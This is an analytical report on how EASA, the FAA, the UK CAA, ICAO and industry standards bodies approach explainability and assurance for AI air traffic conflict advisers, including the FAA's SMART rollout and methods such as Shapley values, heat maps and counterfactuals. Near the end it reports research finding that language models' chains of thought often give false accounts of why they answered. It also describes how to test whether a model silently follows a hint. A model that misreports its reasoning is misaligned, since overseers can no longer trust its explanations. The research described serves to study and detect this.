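The objectives scale with a system's level of authority and its criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. EASA expects engineers and investigators to need explanations at every AI level, so how demanding the objectives for those explanations are depends mostly on criticality. Authority matters more for explanations to users. A Level 2A system follows a fixed division of tasks and reports the progress of its actions to the user. At Level 2B, the system and the user reassign tasks in real time, so EASA considers communication essential, and they need a shared picture of the traffic.

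EASA also rules out some systems because they are too critical. In air traffic management, the safety assessment gives software an assurance level, from SWAL 1 for the most critical to SWAL 4 for the least. EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, only at levels 3 and 4. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level 4. In conventional designs with independent backups, developers can sometimes reduce the assurance level of items within a component, but they can't do this inside the learned component.

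For the conflict adviser, this limit could matter more than any explanation. If the assessment finds that controllers would often miss bad advice and that this would lead to a loss of separation, the learned part may be assigned level 1 or 2, and EASA would not accept it. A display that helps controllers catch errors might support a less stringent level, but the provider would need evidence that controllers do catch them.

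EASA allows models that nobody can fully explain. One part of its framework deals with the risk that remains when a developer can't open the "black box" far enough to meet all the other objectives. Under EASA's 2026 paper, an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. It is unclear whether a live conflict adviser could ever count as such a tool. Checking each clearance with an independent conflict probe would cover separation but not the effect on the next sector.

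The paper covers models that stop learning before approval and leaves out reinforcement learning, which some experimental air traffic agents use. It also classifies only systems that contain a machine-learned model, so a planner that searches through simulated futures using ordinary code is out of scope. Adding a learned climb-rate estimate would bring the same planner into scope, even if the controller saw identical advice.

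EASA is now widening the range of AI it covers. In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, counts search and optimisation methods as AI and lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Comments closed on 12 August, but the third issue is still a draft, and even the final version will be only guidance.

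### The first draft rules

EASA published its first draft rules on AI for comment on 10 November 2025, in notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The NPA contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are ways of meeting a specification that the authority has agreed in advance. EASA has also been looking to ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard in preparation, to fill in technical detail.

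The draft keeps much of the 2024 approach. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, quotes EASA as saying that the draft limits how critical an AI system can be and does not allow systems to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

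EASA has also kept explainability, perhaps with a different emphasis. It told Halldale that explainability helps operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. In the 2024 paper, explanations were also meant to build users' trust and help them anticipate what the system would do. A single quotation isn't enough to establish that the policy has changed. Helping controllers intervene is the easier aim to test, because an evaluator can count how often controllers reject bad advice.

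The ethics objectives show the clearest rearrangement. Waller shows their material on people's interaction with AI moving to explainability, and their material on over-reliance moving to human factors. For a conflict adviser, that would put the risk of a controller accepting "330" out of habit alongside the design of alerts and displays, where engineers can address it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, including air traffic control, if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, this would exclude some models that EASA might accept with limits on their use and other safeguards. The association also argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system. These two demands can conflict,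 because a black-box model might perform as safely as the conventional system it replaced even though nobody could follow how it reached its decisions.

The consultation has not yet produced final rules. It was due to last three months, and comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, EASA had still not responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). It had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will connect the general specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (Bailey) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. The second proposal is likely to matter more to air traffic providers, because it should set out how the AI specifications fit into the certification of ground equipment and the approval of changes at a centre.

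## What do American, British and international bodies ask for?

The nearest American counterpart to EASA's concept paper is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024. It contains no list of explainability objectives. The FAA wrote it to find ways of assuring AI in aircraft and related systems for in-flight operations, and excluded AI for the efficient use of airspace from its scope. In slides on the Roadmap, the FAA (2024) gave the application domain as "onboard software".

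A company that wants to sell a conflict adviser to a control centre therefore can't treat the Roadmap as instructions. But engineers face much the same problem with airborne and ground systems, and the FAA relies less on explanation to solve it than EASA does.

### Testing first, explanation later

The FAA starts from the same problem as EASA, which is that nobody can trace a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) back to written requirements. EASA has explainability objectives alongside learning assurance, but the FAA's Roadmap mentions explainability only as a topic for further research. The FAA relies more on testing, with extensive stress tests of the learned component followed by tests of the system and the whole aircraft. It also proposed that industry write a standard for validating black-box algorithms, for uses where testing from the outside is adequate. It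 did not specify those uses, but under such a standard a developer could in principle get approval for a component whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

The FAA has also worked with NASA on Overarching Properties, a framework for assurance cases. The three properties are intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the developer has to show that the specification describes the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. For the adviser that recommends flight level 330, the right behaviour would include providing ensured separation and meeting the level agreed with the next sector, as well as keeping a 5-mile gap.

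The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. The developer would have to show that anything else the model learned from past clearances, such as a tendency to descend flights at one point, can't cause harm. Testers will find such tendencies much faster if they know roughly what the model is responding to. Explanations for engineers may be most useful for this purpose, even under an approach that relies mainly on tests.

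Another research topic is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the output of a learned system and restricts it or hands over to a backup. The FAA asks why the backup should not be the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. A fairly good answer for a conflict adviser is that a conflict probe can reject an unsafe clearance without being able to find a good one. However, the probe may depend on the same wind forecast as the adviser.

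### Fixed and changing systems

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency can assess learned AI as part of a design, and each retrained version has to go through safety assurance again. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning AI, so the developer would have to assure the learning process itself. The FAA gives learning AI lower priority, expects it to stay at an early stage of research for more than three years, and thinks it may need new rules, such as recurrent certification.

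A conflict adviser that adjusted itself after every clearance a controller accepted would count as learning AI. It would be hard to audit because the version that recommended flight level 330 on Tuesday might no longer exist on Wednesday. EASA's draft rules also exclude learning in service.

The Roadmap also warns against personifying AI, mainly because this blurs who is responsible. The FAA says AI "is not accountable for anything", and that responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over tasks. This is closer to IFATCA's position than to EASA's, which leaves accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2. But the FAA was writing about aircraft, and for its own traffic tools it leaves controllers responsible for separation.

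The FAA avoids talking about trust in AI, whereas EASA organises its framework around trustworthiness. But the FAA does want pilots to have a solid understanding of an automated system's modes, operation and malfunctions, which resembles what EASA calls latent explainability.

### What came after the Roadmap

The FAA scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo on AI in aircraft certification for the end of 2024, and papers on specific uses for early 2026. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though some policies may already be final. The FAA also agrees criteria with individual companies in project-specific papers, so some of its current practice may not be public. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from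 2021 to 2024, evaluates methods for verifying and validating AI in aircraft, not in air traffic control.

The FAA has been more direct about ground systems in a research plan for certifying AI in the National Airspace System, which includes air traffic control. It acknowledges that traditional software assurance, including its own, does not consider how machine learning depends on data or address the difficulty of evaluating properties such as explainability. The plan proposes three steps to help close these gaps. It sets no requirements for developers, though, and the FAA seems not to have a settled test of whether an air traffic tool is explainable enough.

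### The FAA oversees its own air traffic control

In the United States, the FAA both regulates air traffic control and provides it. Controllers work for its Air Traffic Organization, which assesses the safety of its new tools under its own safety management system. In 2005 the FAA set up a separate office to oversee that organisation, but both answer to the same administrator.

A reviewer inside the FAA may get data and access to staff more easily than an outsider, who depends on what the FAA chooses to release. But if the administrator has publicly committed to a launch date, an internal reviewer who wants to delay the launch is in a difficult position. Outside the FAA, Congress can demand documents, government auditors can examine a programme, and the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an accident, but a tool doesn't normally need approval from any of them before controllers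 use it.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, leaves most of this arrangement in place. Its policy on internal AI use makes its chief data and AI officer responsible for approving new and "high-impact" uses, but the officer delegates approval of FAA uses in line with the FAA's independent legal powers. It is unclear when the policy took effect, because its header is dated 26 August 2026 but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026".

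The policy treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, human safety or critical infrastructure. Staff must move official records out of an AI tool and into an approved recordkeeping system, while the department deletes the prompts and outputs of generative AI after seven days. An investigation can easily take longer than that, so if an air traffic tool used generative AI, any output that staff had not classified as a record could be deleted before the investigation ended.

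### SMART as a test case

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), the AI tool that the FAA put into service in 2026, is testing these arrangements in practice. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence, a software company, in June. SMART is an enhancement within a larger system that will replace the decades-old flow management software at the FAA's national command centre. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) put the contract at $875 million.

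SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions to predict where traffic will build up. It then recommends routes and departure times, mostly before aircraft take off. For example, it might predict that 22 flights will reach a sector that can handle 15, and suggest that some leave ten minutes later or fly another route. It doesn't recommend how to keep two crossing airliners apart, such as by descending one to flight level 330.

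The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, also said that "humans will separate airplanes," according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

The FAA started using SMART on 21 September 2026 for traffic around Washington's three main airports. Members of Congress understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. But *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that SMART covered all 22 en-route centres by 12 November, 52 days after the launch. Perhaps the FAA was satisfied early, or had never planned to wait 90 days.

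By then, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause, Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. In their letter of 9 October, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they wrote that they had not seen any safety evaluation or testing reports and asked for answers by 19 October. The FAA's fact sheet describes SMART's purpose and expected benefits but gives no test results. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that on 24 November, after the national expansion, House Democrats were still asking for details of safety testing, training and oversight.

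The FAA may well have completed a safety assessment without publishing it. The lawmakers asked for the signed document, if one exists, and the name of the official who approved operational use. They also asked whether the FAA had cut short any review steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. An unpublished assessment might support a sound decision, but independent reviewers can't check it.

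The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations, whether staff can override one after their facility's leaders have accepted it, and whether the FAA logs which recommendations staff accept or override.

That log could help settle another question from Representative Ocasio-Cortez and her colleagues. Their letter cites a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Such AI needs testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for its operators. The FAA could argue that SMART only advises planners and isn't the principal basis for anyone's decision. That argument would be hard to sustain if the log showed that staff accepted nearly every recommendation within seconds.

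The lawmakers had also heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had consulted the controllers' union and met its bargaining obligations. They worried about automation bias, the tendency of people, especially when overworked, to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. Safety staff who have had no time to learn a tool will find it hard to resist this bias.

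Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said in early October that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*), but he still signed the letter a week later. Because the conversation was private, it gave nobody else anything to examine.

A poor recommendation from SMART is less immediately dangerous than a poor clearance, but the FAA has set a precedent for how much it publishes before a tool enters national use. If the agency later buys a tool that recommends clearances, the case for publishing the safety assessment before national use would be much stronger.

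### Britain

In Britain, a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), regulates NATS. The EU's AI Act is not part of UK law, and the CAA has approached AI mainly through a strategy and a set of principles. CAP3064, its 2024 strategy, covers how it will regulate AI in aerospace and how it will use AI in its own work.

In CAP2970, a paper on building trust in AI, the CAA applies five principles that the UK government set out for regulators in a 2023 white paper. They are transparency and explainability; safety, security and robustness; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government asked for an "appropriate" degree of explainability, in proportion to the risk, and initially chose not to put the principles into law. This gives the CAA much more discretion over the level 330 adviser than EASA would have under its own detailed objectives.

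Contestability means that people can challenge an AI system's decision. The government was thinking mainly of people harmed by a decision, but a controller who can ask "why not 340?" and get a useful answer is doing something similar.

The CAA's older safety requirements for air traffic services, CAP 670, are more specific. Their software section, SW 01, requires arguments and evidence on five points. The software's safety requirements must be right for the system, the software must satisfy them, and developers must be able to trace them through the design. Other functions in the software must not interfere with the safety functions. All the evidence must relate to a known version of the software and known configuration data.

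Traceability looks like the hardest of these for a neural network, but under SW 01, developers need to trace each requirement only to the level of design at which they show that the software satisfies it. A developer might therefore argue that testing the complete model is enough, without tracing requirements to individual weights. The CAA would still have to accept that the tests were strong enough. The rule on known versions is simpler to apply. If the developer retrains the adviser, test results from the old model no longer count as direct evidence about the new one.

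SW 01 concerns evidence about software, so meeting it wouldn't show whether a controller can understand advice such as "descend to flight level 330". But NATS would also have to assess the whole change, including its effect on controllers, under the version of Regulation (EU) 2017/373 that the UK kept after leaving the EU.

### An industry standard for both sides of the Atlantic

American and European regulators are looking to the same industry standard. EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for aviation in Europe, and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee, made up of EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34, is writing the standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. Unlike the FAA's Roadmap, the standard covers both aircraft and air traffic systems.

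Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the same traceability problem that worries the regulators. The committee addresses it by controlling how developers build and test the model. It sets requirements for performance and data quality, and asks for more work where a failure could do more harm. It also separates the learned part from the rest of the system, so that existing standards can apply to the rest.

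The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and they do not require that anyone be able to interpret the model. Safety then depends heavily on the thresholds. For a conflict adviser, someone has to decide how often a bad clearance is acceptable, and then show on representative traffic that the tool stays below that rate.

The first issue also leaves out human factors, so it is unlikely to determine what a controller sees. A developer could follow it closely and still have no evidence that controllers understand the tool's advice. EUROCAE has scheduled a separate report on human factors for the end of 2026.

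The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning by models that don't change in service, although the draft's title in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) refers to AI in general. The first issue therefore excludes reinforcement learning, on which EUROCAE plans a report for mid-2027.

The draft also limits how critical the learned part can be. For air traffic software the limit is SWAL 2, one level more critical than EASA's 2024 paper allows. A conflict adviser at SWAL 2 could therefore meet the industry standard but exceed EASA's limit.

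The committee has had trouble finishing the document. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 after a second ballot. EUROCAE's annual report, released that month, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and the standard seems not to have been published since. Once it is, developers will still be free to use another method unless a regulator makes the standard mandatory. Its practical force will come from regulators accepting it as a way to comply with their rules.

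### The global rules

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, does not appear to have adopted a standard on how AI should explain its advice to controllers. Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, sets general rules for air traffic services that still apply. It allows a significant safety-related change only after a safety assessment has shown that the result will be acceptably safe and users have been consulted. An AI conflict adviser would almost certainly be such a change.

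ICAO's guidance also recommends that a state which both regulates and provides aviation services keep the two functions clearly separate. The FAA's internal oversight office is one way to do this, and ICAO leaves states considerable freedom in how they organise the separation.

| Document | Binding force | Explanation | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA Roadmap | None; sets out plans for aircraft | A research topic | Doesn't cover review of ground tools |
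| U.S. Department of Transportation AI policy | Mandatory inside the department, with waivers | General transparency only | Delegates approval of FAA uses |
| CAP2970 | Guidance | A principle, applied in proportion to risk | CAA is separate from NATS |
| CAP 670, SW 01 | CAA requirements for air traffic services | Evidence about the software | CAA reviews the provider's evidence |
| SAE International and EUROCAE draft standard | Voluntary unless a regulator requires it | Relies on performance and process; leaves out human factors | Left to the regulator |
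| ICAO Annex 11 | Binds states unless they notify a difference | No specific rule for AI advice | Left to each state |

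## What can be explained about a black-box prediction?

EASA wants developers to explain what a learned model produces, but leaves them to find a method that works for air traffic. Most candidate methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains the output after the model has produced it. The most important property of such an explanation is its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what caused the output.

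### A predictor and a policy

Some black-box models predict what will happen without recommending what to do. *Securing Autonomous Air Traffic Management* (2023) describes a neural network that predicts an aircraft's path and arrival delay from past flights, the weather and details such as aircraft type and airline. A network trained to classify conflicts gives the controller less information. It might output "90% risk" for two airliners without showing where they will be closest or how far apart they will be at that point. Designers can add some of this information. In *Designing Explanations for AI-driven Trajectory Predictions*, Tuor describes a prototype that draws the probability of an aircraft being in each place at successive times.

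A reinforcement-learning policy maps the traffic picture directly to an instruction. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a small policy that Project Bluebird trained to control two aircraft at the same level. The policy takes ten numbers as input. Four describe each aircraft: the turns needed towards the next two route points, the distance from the centre of the route and the time since the last instruction. The other two are the distance and bearing between the aircraft. The policy then chooses one of five actions, which are to do nothing or to turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right.

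During training, software projected both aircraft forward and penalised the policy if they were going to pass close together. The penalty for passing 5 miles apart was about twenty times the penalty for passing 10 miles apart. The finished policy doesn't make this projection. It outputs only a turn, without a predicted path or an estimate of how close the aircraft will come.

The rejected alternatives are almost as hard to recover. A policy of this type assigns a probability to each action, so a display could show that "turn left" ranked second, but not what would have happened after a left turn, because nobody has calculated that.

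Controllers give one instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees", rather than seven 10-degree turns in a row. To produce such an instruction, Carvell and colleagues stop the simulated clock, query the policy repeatedly and add up its outputs. An explanation of a single output would account for only 10 of those 70 degrees.

### Sharing out the credit

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they share a payout fairly among players. For input *i*, the value is

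$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* keep their real values. The bracket is what adding *i* changes, and the fraction averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

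Suppose a conflict network has only two inputs, the aircraft's levels and their tracks, and gives a 90% risk for the two airliners on crossing tracks. The network must receive a value for every input, so the developer has to replace any that is missing. The invented figures below compare two replacements for the levels, average traffic and levels 1,000 feet apart.

| Real inputs kept | Risk, levels replaced by average | Risk, levels replaced by 1,000 feet apart |
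|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 5% |
| Levels only | 20% | 20% |
| Tracks only | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |
| **Shapley value of levels** | 35 points | 47.5 points |
| **Shapley value of tracks** | 45 points | 37.5 points |

With the average replacement, adding the levels first raises the risk by 10 points and adding them second raises it by 60, so their Shapley value is 35, the mean of the two. The tracks' value is 45. Together the values add up to 80, the difference between the 90% output and the 10% starting point. Shapley values always add up to this difference. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) notes that they are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties, including this one.

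The second replacement reverses the ranking, even though the network and the traffic are the same. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), which applies Shapley values to trajectory prediction, also treats dropping or replacing inputs as part of the definition of their importance. The claim that the tracks mattered most is therefore incomplete unless the developer states what they were compared with.

The values also don't show how the inputs combine. In the first column, neither input raises the risk much alone. Most of the risk comes from having both, and the method splits this joint effect equally between them. The calculation also produces the 10% in the second column, which is roughly what the network would output if one aircraft were 1,000 feet lower, but only uses it in an average. A controller would probably find that number more useful than the values.

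With ten inputs there are 1,024 combinations to run, and with a hundred there are about 10³⁰, so programs such as SHAP estimate the Shapley values. For the network in *Securing Autonomous Air Traffic Management*, SHAP identified aircraft type, requested cruising level and market segment as influential inputs. A controller can't do anything with the finding about market segment, but an engineer should want to know why an airline's segment affects a flight path. It may stand in for how the airline flies or be an accident of the data.

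### What a heat map measures

Another way to rank inputs is to change each one slightly and measure how much the output changes relative to the change in the input. That ratio approximates the gradient, and a display of gradients is usually called a saliency map or heat map. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies this method to a simple routing problem.

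One aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, from the top to a target at the bottom, with a circular no-fly zone of 5 miles' radius in the middle. At each step the agent turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right or keeps it straight. A neural network estimates the total future reward for each choice, called its Q-value, and the agent picks the choice with the highest value. The agent loses 200 points for entering the zone and 2 for moving away from the target. The explanation is a bar chart of how sensitive the highest Q-value is to each of six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

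In Mehmeti and colleagues' sample flight, the aircraft curved round the zone and reached the target. The bars for both the zone and the target were substantial early on. The zone's bars peaked at steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passed its edge, and the target's bars dominated from step 200 to step 315. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its priorities from safety to its goal, with "heightened awareness" near the zone.

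The experiment can't establish that reading, because the zone's coordinates never changed during training. The network could have learned to avoid the middle of the grid from the aircraft's position alone, in which case its sensitivity to a moving zone would be an untested by-product. Moving the zone 8 miles to the left and watching where the aircraft went would be a fairly decisive test. Mehmeti and colleagues didn't run this kind of check or test the bars with controllers, and they leave counterfactual explanations for later work.

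Measuring what affects the highest Q-value also may not explain the agent's choice. Suppose the network scores left, straight and right at 50, 48 and 47, and bringing the target a mile closer adds 5 to all three. The target gets a tall bar even though the agent turns left either way. To explain the choice, the bars would have to show what changes the gap between left's score and the other two.

Gradients can also miss a cause. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* gives the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient is zero on the flat part, so none of the output is attributed to the input that caused the rise. A conflict network could behave like this once two aircraft are heading for a near miss. Its risk figure is already close to 100%, so a slightly smaller distance between the aircraft barely changes it, and the map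 marks that distance as unimportant.

Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, partly avoid this by making about a thousand larger, random changes to aircraft positions and speeds and fitting a slope to the results. They intended these maps for certifiers. In one case, the policy instructed an aircraft to hold its speed, and the map gave a low score to the nearest aircraft, just ahead, and a high score to one behind. Guo and colleagues suggest that the traffic behind was the bigger threat because the aircraft was slower than all those around it. They may well be right, but they inferred this from the traffic, and the map fits equally well with a policy that fails to account for the aircraft in front.

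"Heat map" can also mean a chart of the policy's actions. The analyst varies two inputs, such as the distance and height of another aircraft, and colours each square by the policy's action in that situation. The chart is accurate for the situations it shows, since every square is a real output, but all the other inputs stay fixed. If each of the ten inputs to Carvell and colleagues' policy could take ten values, a 10-by-10 chart would cover 100 of the ten billion possible situations. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, built both kinds of map and an agent whose readable rules show whether it is following its route or evading traffic, and tested them with 26 people.

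### Copying the policy into a tree

A surrogate explanation replaces the policy with a simpler copy that people can read. (EASA also uses "surrogate" for fast copies of slow simulations.) Guo and colleagues recorded what two reinforcement-learning policies did in simulated traffic, where every 12 seconds each aircraft could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They then trained decision trees to choose the same actions.

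These were "soft" trees, in which each branching point weighs all the inputs, up to 42 for six aircraft, and gives a probability of going left or right. Because that is still too much to read, the controller's display highlights only the input with the largest weight at each branching point on the chosen path. In the worked example, an aircraft slowed down before an intersection, and the display highlighted its distance from its destination, the third-nearest aircraft's distance from its destination, and the gap to the nearest aircraft, which is the only one of the three that sounds like a reason a controller would give.

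Guo and colleagues measured how often the tree and the policy chose the same action. With three layers of branching, their better soft tree matched one policy 79% of the time in the first traffic scenario, so about one in five of its explanations would have been for an instruction the policy did not give. The best result was 98%, for a six-layer tree copying the other policy in the second scenario.

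They compare these figures with the 33% that random guessing would achieve, which is too easy a standard. A tree with a single branching point matched that second policy 89% of the time in the same scenario, so most of the policy's behaviour there was probably very simple, perhaps because it usually gave the same instruction. The few per cent of cases where tree and policy disagree could then include many of the difficult conflicts, and an average over all situations wouldn't show whether they do.

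Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the tree uses the same inputs as the network. If two inputs always change together in the recorded traffic, a tree that uses one will match a network that uses the other until the inputs change separately. The developer could instead discard the network and let the tree control the traffic. The explanation would then be faithful by construction, but the developer would have to test the tree as a new system.

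### What would have changed the advice?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would have altered the output, for example "if aircraft B were higher, no instruction would have been given". *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of how a future trial of Project Bluebird's agent might be assured, suggests a similar explanation, in which the agent turned aircraft A left because B was closing from the right, and would not have done so if B had been 5 miles further away.

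A counterfactual explanation comes closest to the way one controller questions another, and it is easy to check by rerunning the case with aircraft B moved. If the model no longer gives the instruction, the explanation is true of the model, and there is no dispute about averages or slopes.

It is difficult to choose which true statement to show. The same instruction might not have been issued if B had been higher, slower or 5 miles away, or if A had received its last instruction more recently. That last case is a real possibility for Carvell and colleagues' policy, which takes the time since the last instruction as an input and was penalised in training for issuing instructions too often. A display that always showed the statement about aircraft B would be accurate, but it would hide any effect of this timing, which a controller would want to know about.

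Methods that look for the smallest change to the inputs can also produce impossible traffic situations. *RACCER* (2023) argues that counterfactuals for reinforcement learning must be reachable, meaning that the altered situation could come about, and reasonably certain to lead to the stated result. It also distinguishes explanations of what could have been different in the past from explanations of what someone could do next. Timing is another problem in air traffic, because a policy that gives no instruction when B is 1,000 feet higher may give it six seconds later, at the next radar update. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have studied counterfactuals less for reinforcement learning than for ordinary classifiers.

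A counterfactual describes only how the model would respond to different inputs. If the adviser would have given no advice with aircraft B higher, that doesn't establish that giving none would have been safe.

### Language models that give reasons

A language model can write down its reasons in English, which seems to avoid these problems, but recent work on language-model controllers has mostly not tested whether it does.

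Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine language models act as the controller for a real sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay by answering the pilot's recorded transmissions. Another model graded a selection of the answers out of 5. The average scores were 4.1 for handling call signs and 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who regraded 180 answers scored them about a point higher but also rated correctness lowest. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty was that the models had no live traffic or weather data. Most of the prompts included an instruction not to narrate reasoning, so the experiment tested the models' transmissions but not the reasons behind them.

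The study does contain a good example of finding a cause, though. Under the most restrictive prompt, a model kept answering "Roger" and missed a required handover to the next airport's controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the handover with the right frequency, so its own previous answers had caused the mistake. A written justification of "Roger" would have been very unlikely to mention that cause.

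In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained a language model to choose whether a drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Its agreement with the correct answers rose from 27% to 88%, and near mid-air collisions fell from 3.4–4.0 per simulation run to 1.0–1.9. They capped each answer at about ten tokens, or a few words, because even a short answer took roughly 0.2 seconds per drone and longer reasoning would have been too slow for dense traffic.

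Sharifi and colleagues call the resulting policies interpretable, which seems like an overstatement. The "correct answers" used in training came from hand-written if-then rules that anyone could read. The trained model has seven billion parameters, follows those rules most of the time, and gives no reasons for its answers.

Even if a future model wrote "B is converging at the same level, so descend A", that explanation might not be faithful to how the model chose the clearance. If the model writes the sentence after choosing, the sentence can't have caused the choice. If it writes its reasoning first, as a chain of thought, the words feed into the answer and may have influenced it. But *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites experiments in which such chains often made false claims about why a model had answered as it did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The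 Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful, but not entirely.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work that cut chains of reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good score on exam questions can't be assumed to carry over to conflict resolution. A developer would have to repeat the tests on air traffic scenarios. For example, they could change "converging" to "diverging" in the model's reasoning and see whether it still recommends the descent. They could also add a remark to the prompt that the supervisor prefers descents, then check whether the model follows the hint and, if so,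 whether its reasons mention it.

### The case for using a black box anyway

Defenders of black boxes can accept most of this. They argue that a model which predicts or decides better prevents more accidents than a worse one with good explanations, and that people can check an answer without knowing how the model reached it.

There is some evidence that learned policies perform better. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a learned policy caused fewer secondary conflicts (new ones created by solving the original) than analytical methods did. Ngoune Tsaka (2026), in *Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning-Based System for Mid-Term Conflict Resolution*, judged a learned resolver a promising compromise between computing speed, efficiency, simple commands and keeping to the flight plan, though this doesn't show that it was clearly better.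 Carvell and colleagues' policy lost separation in one of 100 test runs, compared with nine for a version trained with a larger choice of turns, but it also issued about 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds for two aircraft, which no controller would accept.

Checking the output is the stronger half of the defence. A conflict probe can reject an unsafe turn regardless of what produced it, and can test for ensured separation by assuming that no further instruction follows. But some good instructions are safe only because of what comes next, such as a turn back towards the route before the sector boundary. A policy with no plan can't supply that next step, so the probe has to reject such instructions or assume a next step. The probe also has to run when the policy recommends nothing, since a conflict the policy misses produces no output to check.

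*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* opposes using black boxes in any decision where human life is involved. That seems too strong for an advisory system whose every instruction is independently checked. Engineers still need to know why the system gave a bad instruction, because catching one bad turn doesn't show them when the policy will produce another. However, the Bluebird case study points out that if the training rewards give too little weight to a rare danger, the agent will be consistently wrong in ways that explanation methods alone are unlikely to expose.

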